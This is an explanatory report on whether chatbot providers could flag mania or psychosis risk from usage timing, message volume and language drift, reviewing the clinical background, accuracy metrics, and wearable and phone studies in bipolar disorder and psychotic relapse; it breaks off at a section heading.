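# Using behavioral usage signals to detect mania or psychosis risk in chatbot users

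## Mania, psychosis and the signals a chatbot provider can see

Chatbot companies generally record what each user writes and when. Mania and psychosis change how much people sleep, how much they say and how coherently they think, so an episode might show up in those records before anyone close to the person notices. Psychiatric researchers have looked for similar signs in data from phones and wristbands for over a decade, mostly in patients who already have a diagnosis. Reports of AI-associated psychosis, meaning delusions that appear alongside intense chatbot use, regardless of which caused which, have since raised the question of whether chatbot companies could do the same.

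### The conditions

Mania is a distinct period of elevated or irritable mood and raised energy. According to Johns Hopkins Guides' *Mania*, the DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual, requires the period to last at least a week, or any length of time if the person needs hospital care, and to be a noticeable change from the person's usual behavior. Typical signs include a reduced need for sleep, pressured speech (fast talk that is hard to interrupt), racing thoughts, distractibility and a surge of purposeful activity. Some people also spend recklessly or take other risks. Hypomania is the milder form. The criteria in WTCS's *8.2 Basic Concepts of Bipolar Disorders*, an open nursing textbook, require four consecutive days and at least three symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable. The textbook's example of reduced need for sleep is a person who feels rested after three hours. This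 differs from insomnia, in which the person wants to sleep but can't.

People who have these episodes usually have bipolar disorder. Type I requires at least one manic episode; type II requires hypomania and at least one episode of depression, with no history of mania. WHO's *Bipolar disorder* (2025) estimates that 37 million people, about 1 in 200, live with the condition.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person with psychosis may have delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence; hallucinations, such as voices that nobody else hears; and disorganized thought, which listeners notice as incoherent speech. Psychosis is a state, not a diagnosis. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs and lack of sleep among the possible causes. Psychosis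 therefore overlaps with mania, and a person in a manic episode may believe that they are famous or that a neighbor is spying on them.

Psychotic disorders affect roughly 0.3% to 1% of people (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse*). New cases are far rarer. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year, with wide variation between places. If a million chatbot users resembled the general population, about 5,000 would have bipolar disorder, but only about five would develop a psychotic disorder for the first time in a given week.

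A relapse is the return or clear worsening of symptoms in someone who already has a diagnosis, so a first episode is not a relapse. Up to 80% of patients relapse at least once within five years of a first psychotic episode. Some of the studies that Ghelfi and colleagues reviewed used a hospital admission, an emergency visit or a change of medication as a proxy for relapse.

### How fast an episode develops

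The prodrome is the period of early change before a full episode, and its length limits how far ahead a warning could come. *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder* (Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 studies covering 1,809 adults. In five of those studies, the prodrome of a manic or hypomanic relapse lasted between 7 and 30 days on average. Another study found that it lasted four and a half weeks, and nearly seven weeks in patients whose latest episode had included psychotic symptoms.

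Psychotic relapse can come faster. Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues (2013) report in *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* that caregivers put the average gap between the first recognizable symptoms and the return of psychosis at 16 days, and that for several patients it was only a few days. *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale*, an analysis of three relapse-prevention trials, likewise found a more abrupt onset than earlier work described.

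First episodes usually build much more slowly. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, searched the health records of 1,545 patients in south London. Among patients with an early psychotic symptom on record, clinicians had typically first noted one about a year and a half before the recorded onset of the illness. Estimates for first episodes of mania vary widely. One study in the bipolar review found an average prodrome of six weeks, and another found 33 months.

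A detector that suits one of these timescales may miss changes on the other. Checking users once a fortnight could miss most of the run-up to a relapse, while a system that compares each week only with the few weeks before it may never register a change that takes eighteen months, because its baseline shifts as the person changes.

Another problem is that a prodrome can only be fully described once the illness has begun, as *Prodrome or risk syndrome* points out. Until then, the only evidence is a change in behavior, and most people whose behavior changes for a week are not about to have an episode. The signs before a relapse are somewhat distinctive. Andrade-González and colleagues found that patients reported more talking, racing thoughts, higher energy and overspending before mania but not before depression. The signs before a first episode were much less specific.

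### From symptom to signal

Passive sensing means collecting data from a device without asking the person to do anything. A phone can log movement, calls and typing speed, and a wristband can log heart rate and estimate sleep. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that mania tended to go with shorter or earlier sleep, more physical activity, more outgoing texts and longer calls. The most robust signals were those that matched the diagnostic criteria.

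A chatbot provider has usage metadata, meaning facts about use other than the words, such as time of day, session length, gaps and message counts. It also has the words themselves, which it could use to measure language drift, the change in a person's writing over time. It has no data from a motion sensor or heart monitor. Both metadata and language drift need to be compared with a personal baseline, the person's own usual pattern, because mania is by definition a departure from it. For example, writing at 3 a.m. is not a symptom in someone who has always done so.

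The table below lists the traces each symptom might leave. The middle column is inferred from the clinical descriptions, and the markers in it are unproven.

| Symptom | Possible trace in chatbot records | Ordinary causes of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for sleep | Messages through the night, with no late start the next day | Shift work, a new baby, insomnia, travel |
| Pressured speech | More messages, longer messages, shorter pauses between them | A deadline, dictation, pasted text |
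| Racing ideas, distractibility | Topic jumps; many conversations begun and dropped | Multitasking, several people on one account |
| Surge of activity, inflated self-esteem | Many new projects at once, large spending plans | A new job, a real business |
| Disorganized thought | Less coherent text, sentences that do not follow from each other | Haste, alcohol, a second language |
| Delusions | Content: persecution, secret messages, a special mission | Fiction, role-play, religious belief, a true complaint |
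| Social withdrawal | More hours with the chatbot, or silence | Living alone, a holiday, a switch to another app |

Night-time use seems the most natural signal, but it is also the easiest to misread. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the donated chat histories of 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for the rest. Because the study concerned depression, it suggests that night-time use can come from an illness quite different from mania. The researchers also could not tell whether insomnia, rumination, caregiving or shift work explained the night-time use.

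It is also unclear how early sleep changes before mania. One study in the bipolar review found that sleep often dropped a day before a shift into mania or hypomania. *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?* found that hours of sleep did not distinguish the prodrome from normal periods, and that shorter sleep became a significant sign only more than two weeks into the episode. If the second result holds, messages sent through the night would more often be a sign that an episode has already begun than that one is coming.

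*Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) describes incoherence and derailment, in which speech drifts off topic, as features that bipolar disorder shares with psychosis. Pressured speech is harder to detect in typing, where there are no interruptions to resist, so message volume and pace must serve as proxies. In psychosis, however, volume may fall. Ghelfi and colleagues cite a study of phone records in which relapse was associated with fewer texts sent and received. A detector based only on rising message counts would miss such patients.

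Delusional content is the most direct signal, but it appears in only some messages. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and kept only logs with evidence of delusions. Even in these logs, they classed only 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

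### What the provider cannot see

Sleep is the most important sign that a chatbot provider can't observe directly. Message times can put an upper limit on unbroken sleep, but they can't show that the person slept at all. If an account with one user sends messages at 2:40 and 6:10 a.m., that person cannot have slept more than three and a half hours in between. If the account is silent from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the person may still have been awake. Message times also can't show whether the person woke rested or exhausted, which is the difference between mania's reduced need for sleep and an ordinary bad night.

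A chatbot provider does not know which users have a diagnosis or take medication unless they mention it, so a detector lacks some of the most useful information. Emsley and colleagues cite a five-year follow-up in which stopping antipsychotic medication was by far the most common risk factor for relapse. In four of the eight studies they compare, close to 80% of patients had symptoms again within a year of stopping. A clinic may know that a patient has stopped collecting prescriptions, but a chatbot provider has no record of this.

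An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. If a student uses a shared login until 2 a.m. and a parent starts at 6 a.m., the account will look like it belongs to one person who hardly sleeps. Providers can also miss an episode when someone spreads their use over several chatbots or switches to a new one mid-episode, because each company sees only a fragment that looks unremarkable. New users have no baseline for comparison.

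### Three tasks under one name

Discussions of "detecting" mania or psychosis conflate three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Relapse prediction means estimating whether symptoms will return within a set time, such as two weeks, in a diagnosed patient who is still fairly well. Episode recognition means telling whether a diagnosed patient is manic or psychotic now. First-episode screening means searching a whole population for undiagnosed people who are becoming ill for the first time.

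Episode recognition is the easiest of these because the symptoms are at full strength, but it gives the least warning. Researchers obscure the difference between recognizing an episode and forecasting one by writing "predict" for models that only classify a patient's present mood. Of the 57 studies in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, only nine measured changes before an episode began. All 57 involved people with diagnosed bipolar disorder, some with healthy volunteers for comparison. The ten studies that Ghelfi and colleagues found on psychotic relapse also involved diagnosed patients, and their review excluded studies of people at high risk who had not yet become ill.

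Nearly all the research on these signals is about predicting relapse or recognizing episodes in patients who agreed to take part and whose condition the researchers knew. First-episode screening has a poor record even with trained staff. Specialist services for people at high risk of psychosis reach only 5% to 13% of patients before their first episode. The south London service that Inns and colleagues studied gives talks in schools and reaches out to barbers, betting shops and faith groups, and it had picked up 119 of the 1,545 patients in their sample, or 7.7%. The patients it missed had prodromes similar in length and kind to those of the patients it picked up, and they were already in contact with mental health services. This may be encouraging, because there were early signs to detect, or it may show how easily professionals mistake those signs for something else even when they record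 them.

A chatbot provider has all three tasks at once, and without diagnoses it can't tell which user belongs to which.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Suppose that a detector watches 200 diagnosed patients for a month, and that 20 of them have an episode. The counts are invented.

| | Episode | No episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 153 | 158 |
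| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true episodes that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of episode-free people it does not flag, here 153 of 180, or 85%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct. Here that is 15 of 42, about 36%, so nearly two in three flags are false alarms despite the respectable sensitivity and specificity. Precision also drops as episodes become rarer, which will matter a great deal for a whole user base. Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 patients classified correctly, is 84%, but it is close to useless because a detector that never flagged anyone would score 90%.

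Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it becomes a flag. A lower cutoff catches more episodes but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all cutoffs as the chance that a randomly chosen episode scores higher than a randomly chosen non-episode. The example has 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of one patient with an episode and one without. If the patient with the episode had the higher score in 3,060 of them, the AUROC would be 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC compares pairs, it does not measure how many of the flags would be wrong.

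In the depression study, the best model Sehgal and colleagues built reached an AUROC of 0.591 using only the words people had typed. Its recall was 0.487 and its precision was 0.341, so about 34% of the people it flagged had symptoms above the threshold. About a quarter of all participants did, so flagging people at random would have been right about 25% of the time. The researchers judged the model too weak for screening.

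The abstract of the review by Ghelfi and colleagues gives a single range for "specificity (or precision)", starting at 0.06, but these are different measures. In the review's results, 0.06 is the precision of a model with a recall of 0.77. The model caught most of the relapses, but about sixteen of every seventeen flags were wrong.

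## Phone and wearable studies in bipolar disorder

Researchers have reported some very high accuracy figures for passive sensing in bipolar disorder, mostly from small samples. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, 34 had 50 participants or fewer, and the largest had 207. Twenty-four followed patients for 100 days or less, which is short for an illness whose episodes can be months apart. Eleven took sensor readings only in a clinic. The reviewers also assessed 23 studies that had built predictive models. None had tested its finished model on people from a different sample (external validation), so the reviewers advised treating the results as preliminary.

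### Which signals change with mania

Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, whose study the review covers, found that manic symptoms were stronger on days when patients had slept less and woken earlier. Lim and colleagues used sleep and wake times to estimate each patient's circadian phase, the timing of the body's daily clock. Manic episodes were associated with an earlier phase and depression with a later one.

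Activity usually rises and becomes more variable in mania. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues measured higher energy expenditure in mania than in euthymia (stable mood between episodes). In another Korean study, the number of steps in the eight hours before sunrise was an important predictor. This is probably the closest of these signals to overnight chatbot use, but it helped to predict depression as well as mania, so a provider could not use it alone to tell which kind of episode was coming.

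Average heart rate contributed more than any other measure to the mania model that Lipschitz, Lin and colleagues describe in *Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder*. Results for heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, conflict. One team found it higher in mania than in depression or stable mood, while another found that it rose as patients recovered from manic or depressive episodes. Findings on location also conflict. In one study, patients' phones switched between cell towers more often when manic symptoms were stronger, but in a study of 13 patients, reduced movement was associated with both mania and depression.

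Esaki and colleagues measured light in the bedrooms of over 100 Japanese patients for a week, then followed the patients for up to two years. Manic or hypomanic relapse was more likely in those whose bedrooms averaged at least 3 lux at night, which is still very dim. A single week's reading helps to separate patients at higher and lower long-term risk, but it can't show when an episode is starting.

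Calls, typing and voice change with mood too, but the best-known accuracy figures come from wristbands and rings.

### The main accuracy figures

The highest figures come from a South Korean research group. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning*, used 18 days of wristband and phone data to predict the mood state of 37 patients with bipolar disorder over the following three days. *Prediction of impending mood episode recurrence* extended the method to 135 such patients. Lim and colleagues then used only sleep data, with a model that predicted from 36 measures of sleep length and timing whether each of 111 patients would be in an episode the next day. According to Sleep Review, a trade magazine, the model needs only a person's sleep-wake history and past mood episodes.

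*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* gives two sets of AUROCs for Lim's model. One is 0.80 for depression, 0.98 for mania and 0.95 for hypomania; the other is a range of 0.925 to 0.985 for all three. The two sets conflict only on depression, because 0.80 is below the range.

Lipschitz and colleagues wanted a method that ordinary clinics could use. They gave 54 patients a Fitbit for nine months and asked them to fill in mood questionnaires every two weeks. Their model used 17 measures of sleep, movement and heart rate, averaged over each two-week period, to estimate whether the patient's mania score for that period was above a standard cutoff.

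The most recent large study, *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026), used the Oura ring, a sensor worn on the finger, to follow 178 Canadian patients for an average of 540 days. The analysis covered the 43 who had reported at least one period of marked hypomanic symptoms. The patients' own daily ratings of mood, energy and anxiety reached an AUROC of 0.93, and the ring data scored nearly as high. Combining the two did not usefully improve detection.

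| Study | Condition | Period judged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabi and colleagues | Hypomanic symptoms | The same week | 0.91 |
| Lipschitz and colleagues | Manic or hypomanic symptoms | The same two weeks | 0.852 |
| Lim and colleagues | Mania | The next day | 0.98 |
| Cho and colleagues | Mania, hypomania, depression, stable mood | The next three days | 0.84–0.93 |
| *Prediction of impending mood episode recurrence* | Mania, hypomania, depression | The next three days | 0.95–0.98 |
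| Kim and colleagues | Depression | A week ahead | 0.565–0.581 |

The last row is from the same Korean group as the three above it. Kim and colleagues tried to predict depression a week ahead in patients with bipolar disorder or major depression, the longest forecast in the review. Their model caught about three quarters of the episodes, but its AUROC was close to chance, so it must have raised many false alarms.

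A detector can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 patients and reported an AUROC of 0.88 for manic episodes, but an F1 score of only 0.25. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. For example, a detector that caught 75% of manic episodes but was right in only 15% of its flags would have an F1 of 0.25. For depression, the same study reported a nearly identical AUROC of 0.89 but an F1 of 0.65. The F1 for mania is probably lower because manic episodes are rarer.

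### How early the signals appear

Most of these models detect a current state or predict one about a day ahead. The best-known evidence of an earlier signal is *Day-to-day variability in sleep and activity* (2025), from the same Canadian group as the ring study. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Changes in sleep can signal hypomanic episodes days before they begin*, the researchers followed 164 patients for over a year, and 50 had at least one hypomanic episode according to their weekly self-ratings. The researchers looked for spikes in the variability of sleep and activity. Sleep became more variable about three days before an episode, and activity about two and a half days before. For fluctuations measured over 12 hours, sensitivity was above 90%.

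That sensitivity is hard to judge because the researchers counted any significant change in the seven days before an episode as a correct prediction. Halabi and colleagues report a specificity of 0.80. If this means that alarms occurred on one in five days without an approaching episode, a detector that fired at random at the same rate would raise at least one alarm in 79% of seven-day windows. If it means that alarms occurred in one in five weeks without an approaching episode, a random detector would do so in only 20% of windows, and the result would be impressive. The three-day lead is also uncertain because patients rated their symptoms once a week, so the error in dating the start of an episode may be larger than the lead.

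Other estimates of the lead time vary widely. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes a study by Jakobsen and colleagues in which an algorithm flagged changes in wrist movement roughly 16 days before hypomania and 11 days before depression. Ortiz, Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms*, found a lead time of about seven days for depression. In *Sleep Disturbances in the Prodromal Phase of Mood Episodes*, a small study with motion sensors, disturbed sleep came before two of three manic episodes, but it was just as common when patients were stable, so the researchers concluded that it was not a reliable early marker.

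It is also unclear whether sleep and activity become more or less regular around manic episodes. *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?* found that sleep duration, bedtimes and waking times varied less than usual shortly before mania. Halabi and colleagues found that sleep and activity were more regular during hypomanic symptoms. An irregular period followed by a very regular one could explain some of the conflicting results, but not the finding that sleep was already more regular before mania. A chatbot company would therefore not know whether to watch for more irregular nights or more regular ones.

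The right time scale is also unclear. According to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises health research, sensitivity in the Canadian forecasting study fell as the window widened from 12 hours to a week. In the later ring study, daily summaries worked much better than measures within a day or night, which reached an AUROC of only 0.74. However, the Canadian study tried to predict approaching episodes, while the ring study tried to detect current symptoms.

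### Control charts on a personal baseline

A control chart is a simple way to watch for change in one person. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, applied an early form of them to weekly mood questionnaires. A more recent version uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which each day counts for less as it recedes into the past. It works as follows:

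1. Choose a baseline period when the person is well, such as 28 days. Calculate the mean of the daily values and their standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely they spread.
2. Start a running average, z, at the baseline mean. Each day, update it with the new value x: z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1). The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest day.
3. Raise an alarm if z goes outside mean ± L·SD·√(λ/(2 − λ)). The number L sets how wide the band is.

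The square root accounts for a running average fluctuating less than the daily values. The average gives today's value a weight of λ, yesterday's λ(1 − λ), the day before's λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If the daily values are independent, the variance of z is the variance of one day's value multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is λ/(2 − λ). A small λ makes the chart slow to react but good at detecting small, lasting changes, while a λ near 1 makes it react to single days.

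In an invented example, a provider applies this chart to the minutes a user spends chatting overnight, with a baseline mean of 10 minutes, an SD of 12 minutes, λ = 0.2 and L = 2.7. The square root is √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3, so the upper limit is 10 + 2.7 × 12 × 1/3 = 20.8 minutes. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never flag a drop in overnight chatting.

Suppose the user chats for 60 minutes on each of two nights. After the first night, z = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20, just inside the limit. After the second, z = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28, and the chart raises an alarm. At 25 minutes a night, z would not pass the limit until the sixth night. But a single night of more than 64 minutes would also raise an alarm, and many people have such a night before a deadline.

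Real overnight use would fit this method badly. The usual calculation of a chart's false alarm rate assumes that values are independent and roughly bell-shaped, but most people don't chat on most nights, so the record would be mostly zeros with occasional long sessions. If a user didn't chat at night during the baseline, the mean and SD would both be zero, and one minute of overnight use would set off the alarm. Late nights also come in runs, for example during travel or an illness in the family, which makes false alarms more frequent than calculated. Counting the nights with any use in the past two weeks might work better, but a provider would need to test that separately.

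### BipoSense

BipoSense, a German study that recruited patients between 2014 and 2016, is one of the most careful tests of this approach. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) analyzed location data from 28 BipoSense patients. These patients carried a phone that recorded their location for a year, and a psychologist interviewed them every two weeks to establish their mood on each day since the last interview. The records covered 10,213 days and included 26 depressive episodes and 20 manic or hypomanic ones.

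The researchers expected people to visit more places in mania and to stay less time in each. They grouped the location readings into places and calculated, for each day, how many places the person visited, how often they moved between them and how long they typically stayed. They ran an EWMA chart on each measure, with λ = 0.15 and L chosen to give about one false alarm every 180 days in someone whose behavior had not changed. For the baseline, they used 28 days in which the interviews had found no episode. A chatbot provider would have no interviews to check against, and if it happened to set the baseline during a hypomanic month, the chart would treat hypomania as normal.

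No location measure reached 70% on both sensitivity and specificity. None met the researchers' target for clinical use either, which was to catch at least half of the episodes while flagging no more than 5% of well days. The measures fell short even though the researchers had searched for the best values of λ and L on the same data, which should have made the results look better than they would on new data. The charts of two patients looked promising, with time per place falling in mania and rising in depression, but Guth and colleagues stress that they picked those two because they illustrated the idea best.

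Ludwig and colleagues had earlier tried control charts on more standard phone measures from the same study. As Guth and colleagues describe the results, the sensors did not reliably detect episodes or the weeks before them. Patients' mood ratings were better at detecting current episodes but were also poor at giving advance warning. Personalized limits did no better than established clinical cutoffs. This casts doubt on the idea that a personal baseline would solve the problem, although it may only mean that the mood questionnaires' cutoffs were already well chosen.

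One possible explanation is that some episodes had no early symptoms to detect. The researchers defined the prodrome as the two weeks before an episode and did not check whether patients had symptoms during that time. Some patients describe switching from stable mood into an episode overnight.

Several teams have since looked for better measures in the same data. *Green space exposure predicts manic episodes in bipolar disorder* examines time spent near parks and vegetation. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* examines how much one day's behavior carries over into the next. A study led by Clemens examines daily rhythms of movement. Because the data include so few manic episodes, some measures will probably look predictive by chance. A positive result from any of these analyses would therefore need testing in new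 patients.

### Why the results differ so much

The time horizon probably explains much of the gap. An episode usually lasts many days, so a model that recognizes today's state will mostly be right about tomorrow's. In the Canadian ring study, periods of hypomanic symptoms lasted 10.7 days on average. A rule that tomorrow will be the same as today would catch about 91% of the days in such a period, missing only the first, but would never predict the start of an episode. Lim's next-day AUROC of 0.98 could therefore mostly reflect the recognition of episodes already under way. Kim's week-ahead forecast could rely less on symptoms persisting and performed far worse, but it predicted depression and included patients without bipolar disorder, so the two results are not directly comparable. The time horizon also can't explain the whole gap, since the location measures in BipoSense performed poorly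 during episodes as well as before them.

Studies also differ in how they define an episode and date its onset. In *Ensemble Approach to Combining Episode Prediction Models*, clinicians dated episode onsets at assessments three months apart. Guth and colleagues point out that an error of only three days in such a retrospective date can make a model appear to predict an episode that has already begun. They interviewed participants every two weeks, and their results were much weaker.

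Lipschitz's and Halabi's teams identified episodes with questionnaires instead of interviews. Questionnaires are convenient, but people in mania often don't recognize that they are ill. Halabi and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than a quarter of people with past manic or hypomanic episodes recognized having had one, compared with over 80% for depression. A manic patient who feels well may score low on the questionnaire, so a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm. Using a questionnaire as the standard also favors self-report over sensors, because the same person provides both the self-reports being tested and the answers they are checked against. BipoSense gives somewhat better evidence for self-report because a psychologist decided whether each patient was in an episode.

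The choice of cutoff affected the models' scores much more than their accuracy. Halabi and colleagues required a score of at least 10 on the Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale, a five-question form. When they repeated the analysis of the sleep data with the standard cutoff of 6, the number of patients with symptoms rose from 43 to 93, and the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. But the correlation between the two models' scores for the same periods was only 0.016. Two models that detect the same condition ought to rank the same periods in a similar order, so at least one of them seems to have learned something other than the severity of hypomania.

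Another reason is leakage, which occurs when a model is tested with information it would not have in real use. Lipschitz and colleagues trained their model on the earlier part of each patient's record and tested it on the later part, so it had already seen every patient in the test. Their method also lets the model learn how often each person has symptoms. Only 30 of the 54 patients ever scored above the cutoff for mania. If every patient contributed the same number of two-week periods, a detector that ignored the Fitbit data and always gave those 30 people a higher score than the other 24 would reach an AUROC of about 0.76 across the full dataset. This detector relies on hindsight, but it shows how much of an AUROC of 0.852 could come from knowing the patient. A clinic with years of records could legitimately use that knowledge, but a chatbot provider would have none of it for a new user.

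In one study from the review, of speech in 21 inpatients, the best AUROC was 0.886 when the model worked within individuals and 0.727 when it worked across them. Leakage of this kind does not explain the result of Halabi and colleagues, who kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. However, their model still had the easier task of recognizing symptoms in the same week. The length of the data segments is also unclear, because the paper gives it as seven days in one place and more than seven in another. The strongest markers were measures of spectral entropy, roughly how irregular a series is, and some versions of that measure are lower for shorter series. If the symptomatic segments were shorter than the well ones, part of the apparent regularity of hypomania could be an artifact.

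Sample size makes all of this harder to sort out, and the number of episodes matters more than the number of patients or days. Lipschitz and colleagues had 13,860 days of data but only 15 two-week periods with manic symptoms in their test set. The model flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 80% with a confidence interval from 60% to 100%. Their percentages imply that it also flagged 14 of the 141 other periods, so the likelihood that a flagged patient had manic symptoms was about 46%. The researchers use the model's overall accuracy, 89%, as this likelihood when they suggest that a clinician who knew of it would want to contact the patient. Never flagging anyone would have been 90% accurate. A 46% likelihood might still justify a phone call from a clinic, where a conversation takes little effort and the patient is expecting to hear from someone.

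Exclusions reduce the samples further and are not random. Lipschitz and colleagues note that Cho's study discarded over 88% of its data by using only complete days, and that the larger Korean study excluded 45.5% of its participants for lack of data. Patients who wear a device every day for months may well be steadier or better supported than those who don't. The Canadian studies analyzed only people who had become hypomanic. In the 2026 study, this left out 135 of the 178 patients, and the researchers also removed periods of depression from the comparison. Their specificity of 88% therefore applies only to well periods in people who had hypomanic symptoms at some other time. It does not measure how often the ring would raise a false alarm in patients who never became hypomanic or who were sleeping badly because of depression.

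## Phone and wearable studies of psychosis relapse

Most of the evidence on detecting psychotic relapse with phones and wearables comes from two samples, with fewer than 100 patients in total. Ghelfi and colleagues found ten studies that used AI to detect relapse, but four of them analyzed the same group of patients in New York and three drew on one project in Athens. The remaining three used Facebook posts, other social media or internet searches.

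Reported AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 and specificity from 0.71 to 0.88 (the 0.06 in the review's abstract is a precision value). Only two of the ten studies reported specificity, and both measured it in patients who relapsed at some point, so neither figure shows how often a model would flag a patient who stayed well.

### What counted as a relapse

The New York study, CrossCheck, gave outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder an Android phone to carry for a year. All of them were at high risk because they had needed hospital or crisis care in the previous 12 months. *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) counts any of these events as a relapse: a psychiatric admission, serious suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury, violence that caused harm, or a marked increase in care together with a 25%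 rise in a symptom score. *Predicting Psychotic Relapse in Schizophrenia With Mobile Sensor Data* (Zhou, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser rule, in which either the extra care or the change in score was enough.

Some of these events are not psychosis, since a patient can become suicidal without losing contact with reality. The dates are also uncertain, because assessors met patients only every three months and otherwise relied on medical records. The researchers treated the 30 days before the recorded date as the warning period. But people are usually admitted after psychosis has returned, and the first symptoms may have appeared only a couple of weeks before that. Some of the "early" signs in these studies probably came from patients who were already ill.

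### The CrossCheck models

Of the 63 patients who completed CrossCheck, 20 relapsed, with 27 relapses in all. Only 3.7% of the data fell within a warning period. (The abstract by Adler and colleagues gives 0.037%, but this is a slip, since their own counts of 726 days out of 20,137 make 3.6%.)

Adler and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and then rebuild hourly phone data from periods when patients were well. They counted a day as unusual for the patient if the network rebuilt it badly. In tests on 18 patients who relapsed, the best version flagged a median of 25% of days in the month before a relapse and 12% of other days. Results varied widely between patients. For the worst quarter, specificity was 0.14 or lower, so the model flagged at least 86% of well days. Unusual days also became more common more than 30 days before a relapse and then stayed at about the same rate, so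 the model gave little idea of how close a relapse was.

The researchers set each patient's cutoff using half of that patient's pre-relapse days and tested it on the other half. A deployed system could not set a cutoff this way without data from the person's earlier relapses, which it would lack for nearly every chatbot user.

Lamichhane, Zhou and Sano (2022), in *Psychotic Relapse Prediction in Schizophrenia Patients*, made weekly instead of daily predictions. Their network used four weeks of data to predict a relapse in the coming week, and any flag in the month before a relapse counted as correct. The network had no predictive value when they trained it on all the other patients' data. It improved when they trained it on equal numbers of relapse and non-relapse examples, taking the non-relapse examples from patients with similar scores on a social functioning questionnaire. A clinic could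 collect those scores at the first appointment, but a chatbot provider would not have them.

Zhou and colleagues sorted days into nine typical routines and measured how far each day departed from them. Lamichhane and colleagues later combined Zhou's model with their own, using the lower of the two relapse probabilities so that a week was flagged only if both probabilities were high.

| Model | Tested on | Recall | Precision | Specificity | F2 |
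|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues, by day | 18 relapsing patients | 0.25 | not given | 0.88 | not given |
| Lamichhane and colleagues, by week | All 63 patients | 0.77 | 0.06 | about 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, by week | All 63 patients | 0.66 | 0.063 | about 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Both weekly models combined | All 63 patients | 0.56 | 0.10 | about 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Flagging every patient every week | All 63 patients | 1 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.16 |

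The weekly studies did not publish specificities, but they can be calculated from the other figures. Suppose 37 of every 1,000 patient-weeks fall in a warning period. With a recall of 0.77, the model of Lamichhane and colleagues flags about 28 of them. If those 28 are 6% of all its flags, it raises about 475 flags, and about 446 are false. The false flags fall on 46% of the 963 weeks outside a warning period, for a specificity of 0.54. A patient who never relapsed would be flagged in about 24 weeks of the year. A flagged week was only about 1.6 times as likely as a randomly chosen one to precede a relapse (0.06 against 0.037).

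F2 combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives more weight to recall: F2 = 5PR/(4P + R). Zhou and colleagues' score of 0.23 is more than five times the 0.042 they give for random classification, which is roughly what a guesser would get by flagging 4% of weeks. The model's advantage is much smaller over a rule that flags everyone every week, which would score 0.16 because F2 favors recall so heavily. When Lamichhane and colleagues retested Adler's type of network on the whole cohort, it also scored 0.16.

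The same network had scored 0.37 on a test set that contained only relapsing patients and left out most of their well periods. The study's own model fell from 0.52 to 0.21 when tested on everyone. Most of the difference comes from false alarms in people who never relapsed.

The combined model is the most useful of the three, although it would still flag a well patient in about ten weeks of the year. Its score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried six ways of matching patients and three ways of combining the models, and the score is the best result on the same 63 patients.

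### What changed before a relapse

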